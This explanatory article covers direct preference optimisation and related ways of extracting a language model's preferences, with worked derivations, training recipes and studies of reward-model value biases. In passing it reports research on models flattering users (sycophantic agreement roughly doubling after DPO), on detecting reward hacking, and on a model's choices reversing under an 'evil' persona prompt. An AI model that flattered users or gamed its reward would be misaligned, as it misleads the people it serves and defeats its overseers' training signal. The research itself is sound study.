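# Direct preference optimisation and other ways of extracting a language model's preferences, and the consistency they assume

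## What does it mean to extract a preference from a language model?

Extracting a preference from a language model means using the probabilities it assigns or the answers it gives to work out a ranking or numerical score of what it favours. Much of the current interest comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person has marked as better. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to how the trained model's probabilities can be converted algebraically into a score for every answer. Other researchers obtain scores by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to pursue it, or by having a model choose between options many times and fitting numbers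 to its choices.

Auditors want to extract a model's preferences because, as Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Alignment Auditor*, training leaves no explicit record of the goals it produces, which makes failures hard to anticipate or diagnose. Researchers on AI welfare want to extract them because preferences, if models have any, may bear on whether models deserve moral consideration. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a research programme in *Exploring model welfare* that included model preferences as a topic, and called itself "deeply uncertain" about many of the questions involved.

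### From probabilities to scores

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is 0.02. Over hundreds of tokens such products become extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. A model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x) is called a policy.

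A language model can give a response a high probability without preferring what it says. A one-word reply is usually far more probable than any particular 300-word explanation because it is short, and a stock phrase is more probable than a rare one that means the same. The extraction methods therefore all use comparisons, either between a trained model and an earlier version of itself or between one option and another.

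*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) starts from the two usual axioms of choice theory. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who satisfies both axioms can rank a finite set of options from top to bottom. There is then a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 5, 4 describe the same chooser. If the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences.

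Real choosers, people as well as language models, do not answer the same question in the same way every time. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies the ratings of chess players. It gives each option a score s and makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

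The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. With equal scores, A wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and with a gap of 2 it gives 88%. The formula also converts frequencies into scores. If a model picks A over B in 73 of 100 trials, A's score is about one point higher than B's. The scores therefore give more than a ranking, because the size of a gap measures how reliably one option beats the other.

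The formula assumes that, among three options, the probabilities for two of the comparisons fix the third. If A scores one point above B and B one point above C, then A is two points above C and has to win 88% of the time. This is a strong assumption about a chooser, and it implies further conditions such as strong stochastic transitivity (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C). The formula also depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, so the scale has no natural zero, and the top score marks the best of the options on offer even when all of them are bad.

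In work on language models, a reward is a number assigned to an answer to a given prompt, with higher numbers for better answers. Researchers use the more general term, utility, when the options are tasks, outcomes or sums of money.

### How preference training worked before DPO

The standard method before DPO was reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

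The team then trained a separate reward model to score answers. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking can be split into pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. For the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and had it return a single number as the score. They trained it so that the difference between two answers' scores matched the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first to the second, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with answers as the contestants.

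In the last stage the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted probability towards answers with high scores. A penalty held the model near its starting point. Leaving aside a term that some versions added to preserve general language skills, training maximised the average over prompts and answers of

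r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model, that is, the model before preference training. Beta (β) sets the weight on staying close to the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues add that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. DPO later dispensed with the separate reward model by solving this same objective for r, which is why the log ratio in the penalty reappears there as the reward itself.

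InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy when they had trained on those labellers' data, and 70% when they had not. A single score per answer therefore averages over people who disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

### Whose preferences, and in what sense

"The model's preferences" can mean the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, which the model is trained to satisfy. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT fits "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

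A language model's preferences can also mean the reward that the trained model behaves as if it maximised, which may differ from what the labellers wanted. Suppose the labellers favoured accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the data happened to be long. The model could learn to favour long answers, and its probabilities would then imply a reward for length that no labeller intended. Training also covers a limited set of prompts, but the model assigns probabilities to answers for every other prompt too.

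A language model's preferences can also mean the choices it makes when someone asks it to choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, and so set aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. They offered 20 models two options at a time and had each model begin work on the one it picked. They call the resulting preferences revealed because the model acts on its choice, whereas a model stating a preference only names a favourite. The design borrows from experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have reason to choose honestly. That reasoning applies to a model only if the assigned task matters to it in some way, which is part of what such experiments are meant to test. Still, choosing a task and then starting it is closer to what models do in use than giving an opinion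 about hypothetical outcomes.

These choices do not simply mirror the training reward. Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same job. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even though developers often reward models in training for doing tedious work. Choices also depend on the character a model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the task choices of Gemma-3-27B, first in its default role as a helpful assistant and then under a prompt that made it play an evil character. The two sets of utilities had a correlation of −0.15. So a model asked to choose does so in a particular role, and changing the prompt can reverse many of its choices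 without changing any parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO to make a model follow human labellers' judgements, and they tested it by the quality of the resulting answers. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 acting as judge preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for the best PPO result. These win rates show that training worked, but not whether the score implied by the model's probabilities accurately describes what the model now pursues. Treating that score as an extracted preference needs separate evidence, because the algebra assumes a policy that has fully solved the penalised objective, while anyone can compute the log ratio for a model that hasn't.

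### Three routes and the access they need

The method derived from DPO compares probabilities. The investigator computes an answer's log probability under the trained model, subtracts its log probability under the reference model, and multiplies the difference by beta to get the implicit reward. This requires probabilities from both models for text the investigator chooses, which in practice means having the weights or an interface that, unusually, provides these probabilities. Someone who can only chat with the finished product can't get either probability. *IR³* (2026), which presents a method for detecting models that exploit flaws in their reward, argues that the implicit reward is so closely tied to the policy's own log probabilities that an auditor can hardly tell which features of an answer earn the score.

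Inverse reinforcement learning yields a separate scorer that an auditor can inspect. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output of the trained model with a toxic output of the untrained one. They then fitted a linear scorer on the base model's internal activations to rank the trained model's output higher. The scorer was about 85% accurate. Since the pairs already separated toxic from non-toxic text, the experiment is a better test of whether the method can recover a known objective than of whether it would find an unsuspected one.

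This method needs samples from both models but no output probabilities, and a separate text encoder can supply the features if the model's activations are unavailable. Its main difficulty is identifiability, since many reward functions usually fit the data equally well. Bou and colleagues therefore infer a distribution over reward functions, whose width shows how much uncertainty remains after observing the model's behaviour.

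Eliciting choices requires the least access to a model, because researchers need only its answers. Wang and colleagues queried 20 models from ten providers through a commercial interface for about $800 in total. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the models' choices and corrected for some models' tendency to favour options in a particular position.

Where probabilities are also available, one question can replace many repetitions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of how models choose among economic options, points out that a model forced to answer with a single token already follows a standard economic model of choice, with its logits, the raw numbers it computes for the option labels, in place of utilities. With two options and ordinary sampling, the odds between the labels "A" and "B" follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. However, the formula describes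 only how the token is chosen. A logit may reflect the label and its place on the list rather than the option itself, so the study checks whether logits can be read as stable utilities before estimating anything.

### What a good fit establishes

If one of these routes produces a single set of scores that predicts a model's behaviour well, the model behaves as if it were choosing by those scores. Chawla and colleagues use the word "preferences" in this sense and say they are not explaining the mechanism. Their caution is justified, because the axioms are easy to satisfy. If a program always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, its choices are complete and transitive, and a utility function fits them perfectly.

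Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two jokes was funnier and which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and fitted the same kind of statistical model to both sets of answers. For some language models, including Gemma 3 12B, a single ordering accounted for the city comparisons. The city scores measure something like the language model's estimates of population, but the fit doesn't show whether a score reflects an estimate or a preference. Calling it a preference score depends on the question that produced the choices and on an assumption about what the language model was doing when it answered.

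Some claims in the literature go further than this allows. Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve". Their most demanding check is to retrain the original model on the inferred reward and see whether it develops as it would have under the true one. Passing that check shows that the inferred reward is a good substitute for the true one in training, but not that the model represents the reward or that anything inside it aims at a reward.

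Evidence about how a model represents preferences internally has to come from its internals. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B's pairwise choices between tasks, then looked for a direction in the model's activations that predicted those utilities. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87. They then added the direction to the activations over the text of one task, the target, and subtracted it over the text of the other. Depending on the sign and strength of this change, Gemma chose the target in anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of trials. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

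The direction also followed changes in the choices. It scored harmless tasks above harmful ones in the default role, and the order reversed under the evil prompt. A comparison scorer that saw only the text of the same conversations kept the original order, so the wording alone does not easily explain the reversal. Gemma's choices thus depend on an internal quantity that behaves like an evaluation of the task, which an "as if" fit cannot establish. The experiment does not test whether the model has any subjective experience of preferring one task to another.

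## How does direct preference optimisation turn probabilities into a reward?

DPO starts from the penalised objective given above for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov and colleagues took a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning that gives the best possible policy for a given reward, whereas PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error. Solving this formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the policy, which lets DPO train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

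For example, suppose beta is 1 and a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the model gives the worst answer most often.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the penalty in the objective is beta times the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers drawn from the policy π. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2 but pays a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. A policy that copies the reference model pays no penalty and earns 0.4 on average. The best policy lies between these extremes:

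π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, Z(x) is 1.983.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
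|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.353 | −0.684 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.373 | 1.316 |

The proof that no policy does better takes a few lines of algebra. Write the reward as β × log exp(r/β) and merge it with the penalty. The quantity to average becomes −β × log [π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))]. The denominator is Z times π*, so the whole objective equals

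β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

Z depends only on the reward, the reference model and beta, so the policy affects the total only through the divergence. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The highest achievable total is therefore β log Z, which is 0.684 in the example, compared with 0.4 for the reference policy and −0.30 for always answering C.

Beta controls how far the optimum moves from the reference model. With the same rewards, C's probability rises from the reference model's 10% to 71% when beta is 0.5, but only to 12% when beta is 10.

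### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The optimal policy's raw probabilities rank the answers C, A, B, which is wrong. A still comes ahead of B because the reference model gave it a much higher probability. Dividing by the reference probability corrects for this, so the log ratios in the table rank the answers in the true order, C, B, A, with gaps of exactly 1. Adding log Z (0.684) to each log ratio returns the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

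In a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by noticing that the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and subtraction removes it:

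P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. For C against B the difference is 1.316 − 0.316 = 1, so a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers C 73% of the time. For C against A it is 2, which gives 88%. These are the same percentages that the true rewards give. The cancellation also works for rankings of several answers, under an extension of Bradley-Terry known as the Plackett-Luce model.

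### The loss

So far π* has been the unknown optimum. DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts that policy until the formula predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The loss has the same form as an explicit reward model's, except that beta times the log ratio replaces the reward model's output. One training process therefore produces both the policy and its implicit reward.

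For each pair, the program runs both answers through both models, adds up the token log probabilities and combines the four totals. The reference model never changes and is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts, so every log ratio starts at zero and the loss on each pair starts at log 2, or 0.693. When the model that produced the answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune another model on the preferred answers and use that as the reference. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO keeps two models in memory and the older method keeps four.

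Other methods from the same period, such as SLiC-HF, also train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that SLiC-HF penalises the model unless the preferred answer's log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. This comparison doesn't use a reference model. SLiC-HF can make preferred answers more likely, but it gives no reason to read a log ratio as a reward, whereas in DPO that reading follows from the penalised objective.

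### What each training step changes

A training step moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it fastest. The bracket pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The σ term sets the strength of the push. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, one half when the two answers tie, and close to 0 when the model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

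This weight makes training settle at the right gap. Suppose the policy in the example has reached its optimum, where C's implicit reward is 2 above A's. A pair labelled "C over A" then has a weight of 0.12, and one labelled "A over C" has a weight of 0.88. Labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model produce the first label 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. The frequent small updates and the rare large ones cancel exactly, so the gap stays at 2.

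This balance requires some disagreement in the labels. If every labeller prefers C to A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap can grow without limit. Its size at the end of training then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the strength of the preference. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with one label, so any balance has to come from similar pairs whose labels conflict.

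The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, because its probabilities are fixed. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. The model trained this way degenerated on summarisation, and some of its outputs were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

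DPO can make a preferred answer less probable, because its loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, which can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose labellers in the example had compared only A and B. The loss would then depend only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, which training should bring to about 0.78. Probabilities of 0.507, 0.393 and 0.100 for A, B and C give this ratio, and so do 0.056, 0.044 and 0.900. In the second case, the probability of B, the preferred answer, has dropped from 0.2 to 0.044, and C has an implicit reward of 2.2 although nobody judged it.

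*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why a model trained by DPO with a low beta stopped reliably producing output in the required format. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs kept to the format every time, even with no penalty for diverging from the reference model, because every formatting error lowered its reward.

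### Which rewards the log ratio can represent

DPO replaces a separate reward model with a log ratio of probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this log ratio can still represent everything about a reward that preference data could reveal, even though probabilities have to add up to 1 and rewards don't.

Rafailov et al. call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for answers A, B and C to the same prompt are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices between answers to a prompt, since the added amount cancels in every comparison. They also have the same optimal policy. Adding 10 to every reward multiplies both Z and each answer's term in the formula for π* by exp(10), so the probabilities don't change. The labellers' choices and the optimal policy therefore can't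 be used to distinguish between equivalent rewards.

Their Theorem 1 states that every class contains a reward of the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. It assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward r in the class, finds its optimal policy π, and subtracts β log Z(x) from r. The result is still in the class because Z depends only on the prompt, and by the rearranged formula it equals β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. In the example, this turns both the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 10, 11, 12 into −0.684, 0.316, 1.316.

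Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. If adding f(x) to that reward gave another one, the new policy's probabilities would be the old ones multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities have to add up to 1, so the factor is 1 and f(x) is zero. DPO removes the ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry model by picking from each class the one reward for which Z equals 1.

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO works "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". This is accurate for what the theorem covers, which is that for any reward behind Bradley-Terry preferences, some policy expresses that reward up to an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount matters when comparing scores across prompts. If a second prompt has three answers that all have a true reward of 5, the optimal policy matches the reference model on that prompt, so the three log ratios are zero and so are the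 implicit rewards. Answer C to the original prompt has a true reward of only 2 but an implicit reward of 1.316, so ranking by implicit reward would place it above three better answers.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers. In a real network, all answers share a fixed number of parameters, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the data determine the right policy, as the case with an unjudged answer C showed. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward. The result also assumes that labellers' choices follow a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model, which a later section examines.

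### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label pairs of them. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It even outperformed PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores, although both methods optimise the same objective. The comparison measured the average reward of the policies' outputs, not how closely the log ratios matched the classifier's scores for individual answers.

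In the summarisation test described earlier, which used a 6-billion-parameter model, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%. For dialogue, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations that Anthropic had collected. DPO roughly matched a procedure that needs much more computation, which samples 128 answers to each question and returns the one a reward model scores highest.

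### DPO in current training recipes

DPO has since become a common stage of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on large text collections into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key parts of a typical modern recipe. OpenAI has offered DPO as a fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs. DPO is also used for image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports on leading image generators and found that their developers had settled on combining DPO with a reinforcement learning method.

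Not every developer uses DPO. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that has no DPO stage and instead uses reinforcement learning at the end to handle open-ended preferences. They also complain that most developers publish few details of their recipes, so the published recipes, which are mainly for open models, may not be representative.

In these recipes, the pairs often involve no human judgement. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer counted as better by default, without anyone comparing the two. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from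 the quality of either one.

The developers' own test supports this. Further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a separate comparison, based on single runs, the supervised model scored 70.1. Adding DPO gave 72.7, adding reinforcement learning gave 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. Here DPO improves mathematics and coding, which is far from its original purpose of matching human taste. It sometimes needs adjustment. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using similar pairs on a model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Accuracy fell until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks.

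An implicit reward learned from such pairs favours anything that distinguishes the large model's answers from the small one's, not only quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled with DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on large-against-small pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

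Many recipes also generate the pairs during training. The original, offline form of DPO uses a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO loss updates the policy before the next round. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models from Switzerland, compares the two forms starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO left the score on a test of instruction following at about 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86%, as much as reinforcement learning with automatic checks did. The 70-billion-parameter model gave short and brittle answers when trained with online DPO alone, so the developers ran an offline stage first.

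Online DPO is less simple than the original, because it needs a judge throughout training. For Apertus 1.5, the judge is another language model. It scores 8 or 12 answers per prompt, and Apertus is trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The labels don't record how far apart the two scores were, so the size of the resulting implicit gap has no clear link to that difference. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), on small models from the French company Mistral, describes a version closer to the derivation. A separate reward model estimates the probability that each of two answers is the better one, and the loss uses that probability instead of a hard label. If the estimate is 73%, the loss on that pair is lowest at an implicit gap of about 1, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. The developers found that online DPO matched human preferences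 significantly better than offline DPO did.

Computing an implicit reward for one of these models requires the details of its training recipe, including beta. Apertus 1.5 used a beta of 25 in its offline stage and 0.1 in its online stage, but the offline stage divides each log ratio by the answer's length. For a 250-token answer, a beta of 25 therefore multiplies the total log ratio by 0.1, the same as in the online stage. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, beta is the reciprocal of OpenAI's coefficient, so a larger beta there means a weaker tie to the reference model.

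The order of the stages matters too, because it determines which earlier model is the right reference. In Olmo 3's training, DPO comes before reinforcement learning, and *Thomson* (2026) describes a DPO stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning on research tasks by training it on the decisive steps of earlier attempts. In Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3's reasoning models, DPO comes after reinforcement learning. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, a log ratio against the checkpoint just before DPO reflects only the preference stages. A log ratio against the supervised model would also include the effects of rewards for correct mathematics and working code. For the final Olmo 3 model, the DPO derivation doesn't cover all of the training, because the reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty. Without that penalty, the optimal policy no longer has the form from which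 DPO derives a reward.

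## What can be read off a trained model's probabilities?

Anyone who has the probabilities can compute DPO's log ratio for two models that DPO never touched, and the result still qualifies as a reward. Take any two language models with probabilities π₁ and π₂, and define

r(x, y) = β × log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Now put this reward into the formula for the best policy, with π₁ as the reference model. The factor exp(r/β) turns π₁ into π₂ times a constant, and dividing by Z removes the constant. So π₂ is the optimal tuning of π₁ for this reward, whatever process really produced it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this fact to compare models from different companies, neither of which descends from the other.

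The two models need overlapping support, meaning that each gives some probability to every answer the other can produce. Language models meet this condition almost automatically, because the function that turns logits into probabilities never returns exactly zero. An interface that discards unlikely tokens before sampling breaks the condition, and the reward of the discarded answers then can't be determined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that behaviour does not constrain the reward of outcomes that never occur.

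Because the formula works for any pair of models, finding a reward this way is no evidence that a model pursues one. If someone added random noise to a model's parameters, the formula would return a reward under which the damaged model is optimal, including its new mistakes. The implicit reward has a separate value for every answer, just as the probabilities do, so it restates them in another form. It becomes informative when a short description of it, such as "favours polite answers", predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts, or when it agrees with a reward known from another source.

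### What the probabilities leave open

As in DPO, log ratios can't be used to compare answers to different prompts, because c(x) can take any value for each prompt. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model would rather write poems than sort lists can't find out by comparing the log ratios of its poems with those of its sorted lists. The auditor would have to describe both tasks in a single prompt and see which one the model picks.

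The scale of the reward also depends on beta, the number that multiplies the log ratio. Developers choose beta when they train a model with DPO, but two arbitrary models don't come with one. Changing beta doesn't affect how the answers rank, but it changes how often a chooser is predicted to pick the better one. If two answers' log ratios differ by 2, a Bradley-Terry chooser with a beta of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the rewards differ by only 0.2 and the figure is 55%.

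The choice of reference model matters more, because it can change the ranking itself. In the three-answer example, with beta at 1 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trained policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. The table shows this policy's log ratios against three reference models.

| Reference probabilities (A, B, C) | Log ratio of A | Log ratio of B | Log ratio of C | Ranking |
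|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the true starting point) | −0.684 | 0.316 | 1.316 | C, B, A |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 (a later checkpoint) | −0.348 | 0.316 | 0.217 | B, C, A |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (no prior leaning) | 0.058 | −0.195 | 0.112 | C, A, B |

With the later checkpoint as reference, B ranks first, because most of C's rise had already happened by then. With the even reference, A ranks above B. The order is the same as for the raw probabilities, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change it. Each of the three rows correctly gives the reward that would turn its reference into the trained policy. We can tell which of these rewards the model was trained on only if we know how the model was made.

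### One objective or several

Even with the right reference model, calling the log ratio "the reward the model was trained on" assumes that training fully maximised a single penalised reward. Training usually stops before that point, and probably gets closer to the optimum on common kinds of prompt than on rare ones. The log ratio then reflects both how much a kind of answer was rewarded and how often it came up.

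Several training stages blur the reading further. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe fine-tuning with rewards that come from human preferences, from the judgements of other AI models and from automatic checks of correctness, and one model may pass through more than one of these. Take the most favourable case, in which each of two stages reaches the optimum of its own objective and uses the model from the stage before as its reference. The log ratio between the final and the original model is then

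r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂ + a constant for the prompt

This is a valid reward, but no developer specified it. The stage with the weaker penalty dominates it. If a first stage rewarded helpfulness with a beta of 0.1 and a second rewarded working code with a beta of 1, one point for helpfulness would move the log ratio by 10 and one point for code would move it by 1. To separate the two, an investigator needs the intermediate checkpoint, which developers seldom release. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage maximises a penalised reward, but the formula still assigns one to each.

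### The reward that leads from Gemma to Llama

Christian and colleagues came to the formula through a puzzle about explicit reward models, which start out as language models. In 2025 some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top-scoring tokens were variants of "Love" for a reward model built on Google's Gemma and variants of "Freedom" for one built on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

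In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models from near the top of a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations in wording such as "greatest thing in the world" or "in a single word". The candidate answers came from word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One pair of lists covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which means forming and keeping relationships ("friends", "family").

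When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between groups divided by the spread within them) of 0.40 to 0.43. Both groups still had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

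The reversal matters because a model that gives high scores to certain words regardless of the question would rank them high for both questions. The reversal was less consistent in a second set of lists, which covered five moral concerns. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it was about the worst thing, only care showed the expected reversal. Authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same pattern under both questions, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a value.

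The team then looked for the source of the split in the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared the two models' probabilities for 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, all single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split, including the reversal. The versions that had only been pretrained showed it too, so the split predates any preference training.

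To find out which words separate the two models most, without choosing a list in advance, they treated the difference as a reward: what would one have to reward in Gemma to end up with Llama? Here the plain log ratio failed. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁶ under Llama. Neither model would ever give it as an answer, but its log ratio is 13.8. A word that goes from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. Sorted by log ratio, the vocabulary therefore begins with junk. Christian and colleagues replaced the log ratio with a weighted score. With p for a token's probability under the first model and q for its probability under the second, the score is

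½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The symbol now gets about 0.000007 and the word 0.48.

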